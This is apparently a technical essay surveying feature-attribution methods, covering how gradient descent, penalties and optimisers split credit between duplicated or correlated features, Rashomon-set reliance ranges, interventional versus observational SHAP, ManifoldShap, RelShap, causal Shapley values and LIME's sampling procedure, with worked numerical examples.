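Training has to return one model. Gradient descent on squared error repeatedly moves a linear model's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector. Since x₁ = x₂, both weights always move by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at (0, 0), they stay equal and end at (0.5, 0.5).

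These weights have the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that fit the data. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) describes this as the general rule for gradient descent on underdetermined linear problems. The rule applies when the weights start at zero. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that from any other start, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to where it began. For example, weights that start at (0.3, −0.1) end at (0.7, 0.3).

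Neural networks start from random weights, and the same argument applies to their first layer. The two weights that connect x₁ and x₂ to a hidden unit get identical updates under plain gradient descent, so the random initial difference between them stays the same throughout training. This difference has no effect on the training data, where the two features are equal, but it does affect the output on inputs where they differ, and interventional SHAP uses such inputs. For the network as a whole, the smallest-weights rule holds only approximately. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) discusses a counterexample with three data points and gives conditions on high-dimensional data under which gradient descent still ends close to the smallest-weights solution.

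Near-duplicate features behave much like exact duplicates unless training is long. In the first section's noisy-copy example, the data have a single best solution, (1, 0), but gradient descent from zero first reaches roughly (0.5, 0.5). The remaining error then shrinks about 400 times more slowly, so stopping early gives a model that relies almost equally on both features.

### Scale and penalties

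Suppose someone records x₂ in different units, so that x₂ = 10x₁. A perfect model needs w₁ + 10w₂ = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101. For the input (1, 10), x₁ contributes 1/101 of the output and x₂ contributes 100/101, so x₂ gets about 99 percent of the credit even though the information in the data has not changed. Standardising the columns, so that each has the same spread, restores the even split.

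This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' theorem that availability leaves linear networks unbiased. The theorem concerns the sensitivity of the learned function as a whole, whereas the 99 percent is a share of the credit for one prediction. The two features in Hermann and colleagues' experiments are also correlated but not copies, so there is one best linear combination. Multiplying a feature by ten then divides its weight by ten in the fully trained model, and its credit stays the same. With exact copies there are infinitely many best combinations, and the features' scale can determine which one the network learns.

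A penalty on large weights can also break the tie. An L2 penalty adds the sum of squared weights to the loss, and as its strength goes to zero, it leads to the same smallest-weights solution. *Deep learning* (2021) discusses this connection. In a neural network, an L2 penalty also shrinks the gaps left over from initialisation. An L1 penalty, used in the Lasso, adds the sum of absolute weights instead. For exact copies on the same scale, it rules out (5, −4), which has a penalty of 9, but (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a penalty of 1, so they remain tied. If x₂ has even a slightly larger scale, L1 gives it all the credit, whereas L2 would give it 50.5 percent at a scale of 1.01.

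The solution also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. When x₂ = 10x₁, both weights therefore move by the same amount and end at 1/11.

| Rule that breaks the tie | Credit to x₂ on the same scale | Credit to x₂ at ten times the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent from zero, or an L2 penalty | 50% | 99% |
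| Adam from zero | 50% | 91% |
| L1 penalty | anywhere from 0 to 100% | 100% |

Architecture can have a similar influence. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) studies a family of linear networks with several layers and no explicit penalty. It proves that gradient descent with very small steps minimises a quantity between weighted L1 and L2 norms. So two networks that can represent the same linear functions may still divide their reliance among the input features differently.

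### Gradients that the data do not fix

Images have a milder form of the same problem. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and researchers commonly assume that natural images lie near a curved surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Training examples show how the label varies along this surface but not what the network should output away from it, so they leave the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface undetermined.

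With duplicated features, the surface is the line x₁ = x₂. The gradient of f splits into two parts:

(1 + k, −k) = (0.5, 0.5) + (k + 0.5) × (1, −1).

The part along the line is (0.5, 0.5) for every k, but the part across it depends entirely on k, which the data do not determine.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a network's gradient lies along the surface that contains the data. They divided the length of that part by the length of the whole gradient. For data on the line x₁ = x₂, this gives 0.71 for f = x₁ and 0.11 for f = 5x₁ − 4x₂. To get images with a known surface, they trained a generative network on handwritten digits and used it to generate new 1,024-pixel images, each from ten numbers. A random direction in the 1,024-dimensional pixel space scores about 0.1.

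A classifier with over 99 percent test accuracy scored 0.31 on average. Because the parts of a gradient along and across the surface are at right angles, a gradient with that score has about 90 percent of its squared length pointing across the surface. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs altered to mislead it, raised the average to 0.68. In ordinary training, the score rose quickly at first, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also proved that high accuracy does not guarantee a gradient along the surface. They constructed a task on which a classifier makes no test errors, yet its gradient lies along the surface for nearly half of the inputs and at right angles to it for nearly half.

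In a user study, participants compared two attributions for the same digit 600 times. They judged the one with the higher score to be more structured 315 times and the other 143 times. These results are evidence only about how the attributions look. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random direction along the surface looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the model. They also argue that the part of an attribution that points across the surface explains nothing, however strongly the network responds to it. I find that persuasive for someone who wants to learn about digits, but much less so for someone who wants to know how a faulty scanner would change the predictions.

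Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connected these gradients to robustness. They proved that, for very small random noise, a gradient lies mostly along the surface exactly when noise across the surface has relatively little effect on the output. The best possible classifier is undefined where no data can occur, so it does not determine how a model should respond to noise across the surface. A penalty can determine this instead. For example, an L2 penalty makes a linear model's weights a combination of the training inputs, so they have no component across the data.

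To test this in neural networks, they trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using three kinds of robust training at different strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder and perturbed images along it and across it. With little or no robust training, the output was more sensitive to perturbations across the surface than along it. Stronger training steadily reduced sensitivity across the surface, while sensitivity along it at first stayed about the same. Past a certain strength, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. At intermediate strengths, the classifiers' gradients looked most like those of a separate generative model of the images.

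Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training has this effect. But a clean-looking gradient map from a robustly trained network partly reflects the training method, because a less robust network could classify the same photographs just as well.

### How much equally accurate models differ

Exact duplicates are rare, so it matters how far reliance varies in practice. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proposes measuring this with model class reliance. A model's reliance on a group of features is its loss after those features are shuffled divided by its ordinary loss, so 1 means no reliance. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a given type whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. Researchers often call these near-optimal models a Rashomon set.

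The paper applies the measure to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The researchers could not inspect COMPAS, so they fitted kernel regression models to its scores for 3,373 defendants in Florida and allowed a margin of about 10 percent in loss. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges do not overlap, so every near-optimal model of this type relied more on age, prior offences and charge than on race and sex. Extending that conclusion to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one of these models relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does, directly or through unrecorded proxies.

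Correlated features widen the range. When x₁ and x₂ are duplicates and the label is slightly noisy, the range for x₁ across all linear models starts at 1, the value for a model that uses only x₂, and has no upper limit. The researchers could calculate ranges for linear and kernel models but left neural networks as an open problem.

For neural networks, the usual substitute is to train the same network several times. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, did this for several applications and then altered the inputs, which tests reliance without any attribution method:

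- **Gender and occupation.** They made 100 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in random seeds, and had each rate how similar pairs of sentences were. Their ratings correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether the models rated sentences about a profession as closer to sentences about a woman or a man. The correlation between this gap and the profession's actual share of women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and it was only weakly related to accuracy.
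- **Kidney injury.** Fifteen networks predicted kidney injury from hospital records with similar accuracy. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed some blood tests, performance fell by different amounts. Two networks that differed only in their seed reacted very differently.
- **Genetic risk.** Many genetic variants are near-copies of their neighbours, so the researchers built 1,000 linear scores for eye pressure by choosing different representatives from each cluster. The scores did about equally well on British participants but varied far more on others.

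Differences in reliance like these should produce different attributions, but attributions can also vary when the model stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that this can happen because common SHAP estimators use random samples. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) avoids this by computing SHAP for logistic regression, where a given model always gets the same scores. Any variation in scores as the penalty strength changes then comes from differences between the models.

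In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) estimated how much SHAP rankings vary between trained networks and how much they vary when SHAP is rerun on the same network. They used a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features, ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score, and called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped in more than 10 percent of comparisons between runs. Across 20 neural networks, 87 percent of the pairs were unstable. When they kept one network and repeated only the SHAP estimate, 11 percent were unstable, or 4 percent with a larger background sample.

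The 87 percent probably overstates the effect of random seeds, since the split between training and test data also changed from run to run. For boosted decision trees, fixing the split reduced the figure from 37 to 23 percent. Counting flips also ignores how much the scores differ. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons between tree models, although their average scores were close, at 0.94 and 0.90. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped only 2 percent of the time, so correlation alone was not enough to cause frequent flips.

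Individual attribution maps can vary across seeds, but coarser summaries of them can be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by attribution and correlates the rankings of different models. These correlations stayed stable across seeds for two image networks.

### A range over models or an account of one

Caraker and colleagues derive an impossibility result from this variation. If one good model gives x₁ more credit than x₂ and another does the reverse, a fixed ranking that orders every pair must be wrong for one of the models. I think the argument is correct, but it is only a problem for someone who wants one ranking to describe many models. They suggest averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties. In simulated data, this reduced ranking flips to below 1 percent. On the breast cancer data,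 the two size measures still flipped 30 percent of the time when scores were averaged over 25 models. The flips disappeared when scores were averaged over 50, but the experiment had only 50 models to draw from.

An average attribution can also mislead the person affected by a decision. Suppose a bank uses f = x₁, and the average attribution over equally good models is (0.5, 0.5). An applicant who reads the average might try to improve x₂, which would not change the bank's score. To explain or contest a particular decision, people need the attribution for the model that made it.

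A range of importance across near-optimal models is more useful when the question is about the disease or the genes, because a feature that some of these models ignore is not necessary for good prediction. The range also helps when nobody outside a company can inspect its model, as with COMPAS, and a bank can use it to see that its explanations may change when it retrains its model. But a separate range for each feature hides trade-offs between features. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are duplicates, a good model can ignore either one but not both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore records each good model's reliance on all features together.

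Reducing the variation to one number loses more information. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a score for how much freedom an analyst has to select an explanation by selecting among near-optimal models. The score is zero if at least one feature is among the most important few in all of these models, and the paper concludes that manipulation is then impossible. That seems too strong to me, because the models could share one important feature and differ on all the others.

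Another weakness of ranges obtained by retraining is that they cover only the models the training procedure tends to find. With duplicated features, gradient descent from zero returns (0.5, 0.5) on every run, so the attributions agree even though the data allow any k. Changing the units, the penalty or the optimiser as well as the seed would reveal some of the models those runs miss.

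## How does SHAP divide credit among correlated features?

For the duplicated features in the previous section, interventional SHAP reproduced each model's weights, while observational SHAP split the credit evenly. Features in real data are usually correlated but not identical, so the split depends on the strength of the correlation. Both versions use the same Shapley formula and differ only in the value function v(S).

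Write x_S for the input's values of the known features S, and X_R for the remaining features, which vary at random. Both rules average the model's output f(x_S, X_R), but over different values of X_R:

- **Interventional:** X_R comes from its distribution in the whole population.
- **Observational:** X_R comes from its distribution among cases where X_S = x_S.

The interventional rule pastes the known values into every row of a data table and averages the model's outputs. The observational rule averages the outputs only over rows that already contain those values. To explain a prediction about a 40-year-old, interventional SHAP sets everyone's age to 40 and keeps their incomes unchanged, whereas observational SHAP uses the incomes of actual 40-year-olds. As Chen and colleagues note, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational rule but used the interventional one to approximate it.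 Most popular software still does the same.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the model is f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8. The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), and its average output is 0.

| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The rules disagree only when x₂ alone is known. Interventional SHAP then draws x₁ from the whole population, where its average is 0. Observational SHAP draws x₁ only from cases where x₂ = 1. For standard normal features, the average of x₁ in those cases is the correlation times x₂, or 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

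A feature's score is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can become known:

- Interventional SHAP gives x₁ a score of ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and x₂ a score of ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
- Observational SHAP gives x₁ a score of ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6, and x₂ a score of ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.

So a feature that does not appear in the model gets 40 percent of the credit. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a linear model f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The observational scores are

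φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂),

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁).

The first term in each line is the interventional score, and the second moves credit from one feature to the other. If both weights are 1, the second terms are zero for the input (1, 1), so interventional and observational SHAP agree even though the features are correlated. They disagree when f = x₁ and the input is (0, 1). Interventional SHAP gives both features zero, but observational SHAP gives x₁ a score of −0.4 and x₂ a score of 0.4, even though x₁ is at its mean and the output is average. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output to 0.8, and then learning that x₁ = 0 brings it back to 0.

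Chen and colleagues simulated a model with three features, f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, and explained its output for the input (1, 1, 1). When the features are independent, both versions of SHAP give the scores (1, 2, 3). When x₂ and x₃ are correlated, observational SHAP moves their scores closer together. Rozenfeld's formula gives (1, 2.4, 2.6) for a correlation of 0.8. The sampled estimates also took longer to converge when the correlation was stronger.

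Observational SHAP is much harder to compute, because it needs the distribution of the unknown features given every possible set of known ones. Averaging over rows that match the input on the known features fails when values rarely repeat. If no other row shares a value with the input, the only matching row is the input itself. Then v equals the model's output for that input as soon as any feature is known, and every feature gets the same score, whatever the model is. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that observational SHAP is highly sensitive to such sparse data. Researchers therefore usually fit a distribution first, such as a multivariate normal, and any errors in the fit carry over to the scores.

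### Should an unused feature get credit?

Sundararajan and Najmi proposed an axiom called Dummy, which requires a feature's score to be zero if changing that feature never changes f, whatever values the other features have. The score of 0.4 for x₂ violates Dummy but not Shapley's original axioms.

In *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) also argue that unused features should get no credit, and their argument is causal. They distinguish a feature in the world, such as a person's actual age, from the number entered into the model. Entering a different age does not change the income entered next to it, so when SHAP fixes some of the entries, it should leave the distribution of the others unchanged. The interventional rule does this, which is how it got its name. They conclude that the rule Lundberg and Lee treated as an approximation was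 conceptually right, and that later attempts to improve SHAP by moving closer to the observational rule were a mistake.

Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the observational rule, as do Frye and colleagues. According to Chen and colleagues, Frye's group objected that interventional SHAP evaluates the model on impossible data points. In Rozenfeld's example, a model uses age and whether someone has a driving licence. Copying one person's age into other people's rows can create a licensed driver under 16.

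The same thing happens in the worked example, in a milder form. Among cases where x₁ = 1, x₂ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. When interventional SHAP fixes x₁ at 1, about 16 percent of its draws for x₂ are less than −1, at least three standard deviations below that mean. These draws are harmless for f = x₁, but they can matter for a neural network, because the training data don't determine its output for such inputs.

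*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker version of Dummy, which requires a feature to get zero credit only if neither the model nor the data density varies with it. This allows credit for x₂ in the worked example, since the data density varies with x₂.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that either version tells users what they want to know. Chen and colleagues say that the paper treats the existence of two incompatible approaches as an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values. They think instead that both approaches are useful, and that the choice depends on whether the scores should be "true to the model" or "true to the data".

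Rozenfeld rejects that compromise. He shows that, for two features, the observational scores are the average of the scores under two causal orders. In the worked example, if x₁ causes x₂ and the cause gets credit first, the scores are (1, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, they are (0.2, 0.8). The average is (0.6, 0.4), so he argues that observational SHAP turns a correlation into causal influence in both directions. This is a good reason not to read the 0.4 as an effect of x₂. It is a weaker reason not to read the 0.4 as information, because learning x₂ changes what one should expect the model to output, whatever the causal direction.

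### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues tested their position with three linear models. One was the mortality model from the first section. Observational SHAP gave body mass index a nonzero score even though this model never used it. Including body mass index in the explanation also reduced the relative importance of the four features the model did use. Chen and colleagues suggest that such scores could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its builders left out. They acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find features that stand in for the attribute.

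For the loan model, they used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. If the ranking is useful, the predicted risk should fall quickly. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default far more than following the observational one.

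This happens because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves to the mean. Observational SHAP can lead an applicant to change features the model ignores. Suppose the model is f = x₁ + 0.3x₃, where x₃ is independent of the other two features and the input is (1, 1, 1). Observational SHAP gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), so an applicant who follows it changes x₁ and then x₂, and the output falls by 1. The interventional scores are (1, 0, 0.3), and changing the top two features lowers the output by 1.3. The test measures only changes in the model's prediction. Real applicants cannot set their age to the average, and changing one entry might not affect their actual risk of default.

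The gene experiment instead aimed to find the causes of an outcome. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP score, and counted how many of the 40 appeared at the top.

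Observational SHAP recovered more of the causal genes than interventional SHAP at each position in the ranking, and both did better than chance. The difference arises because the Lasso's L1 penalty tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If the Lasso drops the causal gene and keeps one correlated with it, interventional SHAP gives the causal gene no credit, whereas observational SHAP gives it some. Observational SHAP also gives credit to correlated genes that have no causal effect, so its advantage depends on how the genes are correlated.

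Changing the model also helped. Elastic Net combines L1 and L2 penalties, so it spreads weight over correlated genes. Interventional SHAP recovered more causal genes from an Elastic Net than from a Lasso, and Chen and colleagues judged this about as effective as using observational SHAP with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities that observational SHAP needed took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants credit to cover a whole correlated group can therefore choose a training method that spreads weight across it, and the scores will still describe a model that uses those genes.

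### Keeping to inputs that can occur

Two of Janzing's co-authors later tried to answer the objection about impossible inputs while keeping the interventional rule. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) introduced ManifoldShap, which draws the unknown features as interventional SHAP does but averages only over draws that fall inside a region the user must supply. The user can define this region by, for instance, training a classifier to separate real rows from altered ones or estimating where the data are dense.

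A tighter region excludes more off-distribution inputs but gives the unused feature more credit. In the worked example, the smallest region that contains 99.9 percent of the data excludes very low values of x₁ when only x₂ = 1 is known. The average of x₁ therefore rises from 0 to about 0.17, and the scores become roughly (0.91, 0.09). A region with 95 percent of the data gives about (0.78, 0.22).

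Taufiq and colleagues tested this on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs x₁. They then made a second model by adding 5x₂ to the output, but only outside a region that contains 99.9 percent of the data, so the two models agree on almost all the data. The table gives the share of 500 inputs for which x₂ got a larger score than x₁.

| Method | Original model | Model changed outside the region |
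| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional SHAP | 0% | over 50% |
| Observational SHAP | over 30% | not below ManifoldShap |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

They also used ManifoldShap to look for hidden bias in classifiers they built for the COMPAS reoffending data and a dataset on crime in US communities. On realistic inputs, these classifiers used only race or, for communities, racial composition. On other inputs, they used only two invented columns correlated with that feature. Interventional and observational SHAP both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most inputs and never ranked an invented column first. The test favoured ManifoldShap, though, because the researchers used the same boundary to build the deceptive classifiers and to explain them, while an auditor would have to guess where the boundary lies.

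The way a table was made sometimes shows which feature values can occur together. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses rules from the databases behind many machine-learning tables. In its loan example, age determines a column called "life stage", so a 35-year-old is always "middle". Kernel SHAP, a common estimator that uses the interventional rule by default, pairs the age of 35 with "older". It ranks life stage as the most important feature for a rejected applicant, with a score of 0.23. RelShap fills in only combinations that obey the rules, and it gives life stage a score of zero and ranks age first.

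RelShap needs a list of valid constraints. It can derive them from the database's structure, the query that produced the table, or patterns in the data, and users then decide which to keep. When there are no constraints, it uses the interventional rule. With a correlation of 0.8, neither feature determines the other, so RelShap would give (1, 0) in the worked example.

To test RelShap, Lee and colleagues built a predictor that used only age when an input followed the rule linking age and life stage, but also used life stage when the input broke it. Kernel SHAP broke the rule in 31.8 percent of the feature sets it evaluated, compared with 4.8 percent for observational SHAP with an estimated distribution, 5.1 percent for ManifoldShap and zero for RelShap. RelShap always gave age the larger score, but the other methods ranked life stage first for some applicants. The researchers designed the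 predictor to use life stage exactly when an input broke the rule they gave RelShap, so the result shows that the restriction works as intended, but not that people would find the explanations more useful. They leave a user study to future work.

Such violations can be common or rare in real tables. Standard estimators broke at least one rule in about 5 percent of feature sets on a university database and in over 93 percent on a customer churn table. These figures count only rules in which some columns determine others.

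RelShap does not satisfy Dummy either. Suppose a model uses life stage but ignores age. The rule determines life stage from age, so knowing age is enough to determine the prediction, and RelShap gives age credit.

### Adding causes

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) reject the separation between features in the world and the model's inputs. They calculate how the average prediction would change if someone set a feature in the world and its effects spread to the other features. This requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. If the full graph is unavailable, users can supply a partial causal order and state, for each group of unordered features, whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence explains their correlation. The method also needs the features' distribution, which Heskes and colleagues assume is multivariate normal and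 estimate from the training data.

Their two-feature analysis applies to the worked example. The table shows the scores for x₁, which the model uses, and x₂, which it does not. The last column uses a variant by Frye and colleagues that keeps the observational rule but considers only orders in which known causes come before their effects.

| Assumed cause of the correlation | Causal Shapley values | Causes first |
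| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ influences x₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| a hidden factor influences both | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| x₂ influences x₁ | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| each influences the other | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The model, the input and the data distribution are the same in every row, so a user cannot choose between the rows from the data alone. The variant by Frye and colleagues treats a hidden common factor and mutual influence the same way, so it gives x₂ credit in both cases. Heskes and colleagues call this unrealistic when the correlation comes from a hidden factor, because setting x₂ would not change x₁.

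Heskes and colleagues illustrate the method with bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They assumed that season influences the weather and explained predictions for 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Interventional SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited season, which distinguished a cool October day from a mild December one. The variant that puts causes first gave season most of the credit. There was no correct answer to compare these results with, and Heskes and colleagues say user studies should confirm whether the explanations meet practitioners' needs.

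They also found a weakness in putting causes before effects. For a network that computes whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, both inputs get 1/4 when the output is 1. If a user declares that x₁ comes before x₂, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1/2, even if x₁ has no effect on x₂.

#### Learning the graph from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *Causal SHAP* to infer the causal graph from the data, so that users don't have to draw it. The method uses a standard search, the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables and removes a connection when the two are independent given some of the others. Causal SHAP then uses regression to estimate how strongly each feature affects the label, and multiplies the feature's score by its share of the total effect. However, the search assumes that no hidden variable influences the features.

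In one simulated dataset, smoking and stress increased both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, but coffee had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee an attribution of zero, while Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95. For smoking, Causal SHAP gave 5.35, close to the reference value of 5.22 that Ng and colleagues obtained by applying SHAP to the true causes alone.

Kernel SHAP's interventional score for coffee, which Ng and colleagues count as an error, is large enough to suggest that the model's output changed with the coffee value. Causal SHAP gives zero to any feature with no causal path to the label, however heavily the model uses it, so it would hide a model's reliance on a confounded feature.

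One experiment on two medical datasets added features in order of importance and measured how well a random forest predicted. Causal SHAP scored highest on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, but by a tiny margin. It scored 0.8594 against the next-best method's 0.8589 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 against 0.6263 for colorectal cancer, with standard deviations of about 0.02 across runs.

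#### Causal paths through a neural network

Causal Shapley values become very slow with many features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts integrated gradients, which follows the network's gradient from a baseline to the input. The method needs a causal graph without loops and a second model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. It splits a feature's change from the baseline into the part its causes predict and a remainder. The causes get the credit for the predicted part, and the feature keeps the credit for the remainder.

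In the worked example, suppose x₂ influences x₁ and the baseline is (0, 0). The second model predicts x₁ = 0.8 from x₂ = 1, so x₂ gets 0.8 of the credit and x₁ gets the other 0.2. If x₁ influences x₂ instead, x₁ gets all the credit and x₂ gets none.

Michiels and colleagues ran three tests:

- **Simulated causes.** With 100 to 1,000 features and a known causal model, they compared each method's ranking with the features' true causal effects. For features without causes of their own, causal integrated gradients had a nearly perfect rank correlation. Causal Shapley values came close but needed hours where the new method needed minutes. Both methods received the true causal mechanisms.
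- **Simulated cells.** A neural network predicted how far a cell had developed from the activity of its genes. Causal integrated gradients was the best at finding the regulator genes that drove the simulation, with a score of 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.
- **Real immune cells.** Another network predicted whether cells had received interferon-β, an immune signal. The new method placed genes that regulate the response higher than ordinary integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did.

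In the immune-cell data, both older methods were better than causal integrated gradients at finding genes whose activity differed between treated and untreated cells. For B cells, 77 percent of DeepSHAP's top 250 genes differed in this way, compared with 56 percent for causal integrated gradients. A classifier can use those genes as direct evidence of treatment, whereas the regulators act earlier in the causal chain. Michiels and colleagues therefore recommend their method for finding causes in the data and not for debugging a network.

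### When the assumed structure is wrong

An error in the estimated distribution changes observational scores. If the fitted correlation in the worked example were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the scores would be (0.75, 0.25). A fitted normal distribution can also miss a dependency. Suppose x₁ is standard normal, x₂ = x₁² and the model is f = x₁². For x₁ = 2, the output is 4 and the average output is 1. Since either feature alone determines the output, observational SHAP should give each a score of 1.5. But the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is zero, so they are independent under a fitted normal distribution, and the scores become (3, 0).

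RelShap similarly depends on its constraints. Lee and colleagues warn that small samples can produce false rules. In their example of six applicants, each age happens to occur with only one employment status. A search of those six rows would find that age determines employment, and RelShap would then exclude applicants who could exist. The search also misses a real rule if the data contain even a few exceptions to it.

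Causal methods are especially sensitive to the direction of the arrows in the graph, as the results (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8) in the worked example show. Michiels and colleagues measured this in their simulated-cell experiment by altering a share of the connections among the genes that drive development and recording how well the method still found the regulators. It had scored 97.8 with the correct graph.

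| Change to the graph | 25% of connections | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False connections added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True connections removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True connections reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

False connections did little harm, probably because the second model learned to give them almost no weight. When a user is unsure whether two genes are connected, including the connection is therefore safer than leaving it out, as long as its direction is right. Reversing a quarter of the connections did more damage than removing half of them.

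A different error occurs when the graph omits one of a feature's causes. The omitted cause's influence ends up in the remainder, so the feature gets credit that belongs to that cause. When Michiels and colleagues omitted one of a feature's two causes in simulated data, the median error in the indirect effects was between 74 and 79 percent, compared with about 29 percent when the graph included both.

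## What does LIME report on the same data, and where does it differ from SHAP?

LIME scores features by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs for altered versions of an input. For tabular data, it draws those versions from a summary of the training data that describes each column separately.

### From the training table to a score

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the standard LIME software with its default settings on tables of continuous features.

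1. Summarise each column. LIME cuts the column at its quartiles into four bins, each with a quarter of the training rows, and records the mean and standard deviation within each bin.
2. Sample new rows, 5,000 by default. For each column separately, LIME picks a bin at random and draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Run the model on the sampled rows.
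4. Recode each sampled value as 1 if it lies in the same bin as the input's value and 0 if it does not.
5. Weight each row by exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of columns coded 0 and ν is the kernel width.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the zeros and ones. Its coefficients are the scores.

The kernel width is supposed to set the size of the neighbourhood. According to the LIME package's documentation, the default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With this default, a sampled row that shares no bin with the input still gets a weight of 0.41, however many columns the table has. The neighbourhood therefore covers the whole range of the training data, and rows that resemble the input get only mildly more weight.

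For categorical columns, LIME records how often each value occurs and samples values at those rates. It doesn't use the training labels unless the user chooses a binning method that needs them. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even if two features are highly correlated in the training set, the sampled rows don't preserve any of that correlation.

Interventional SHAP discards less of the correlation between features than LIME does, because it takes the unknown features from real rows, so those features keep their correlations with one another. If two normal features have a correlation of 0.8, about 3 in 1,000 real rows combine the top quarter of one feature with the bottom quarter of the other, compared with 1 in 8 rows in LIME's sample.

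### The two correlated features again

The previous section's worked example used the model f = x₁, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8. The quartiles of a standard normal feature, −0.67, 0 and 0.67, divide it into four bins, and LIME's draws from these bins average about −1.38, −0.33, 0.33 and 1.38.

For the input (1, 1), x₁ lies in the top bin. Because LIME samples the columns independently, the fitted coefficient of x₁ is the model's average output for draws from that bin minus its average output for draws from the other three:

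1.38 − (−1.38 − 0.33 + 0.33)/3 = 1.84.

The output doesn't depend on which bin x₂ comes from, so x₂ gets a score of zero. The table compares these scores with SHAP's for three inputs. The last row shows LIME with binning switched off, so it fits the linear model to the feature values themselves, measured in standard deviations.

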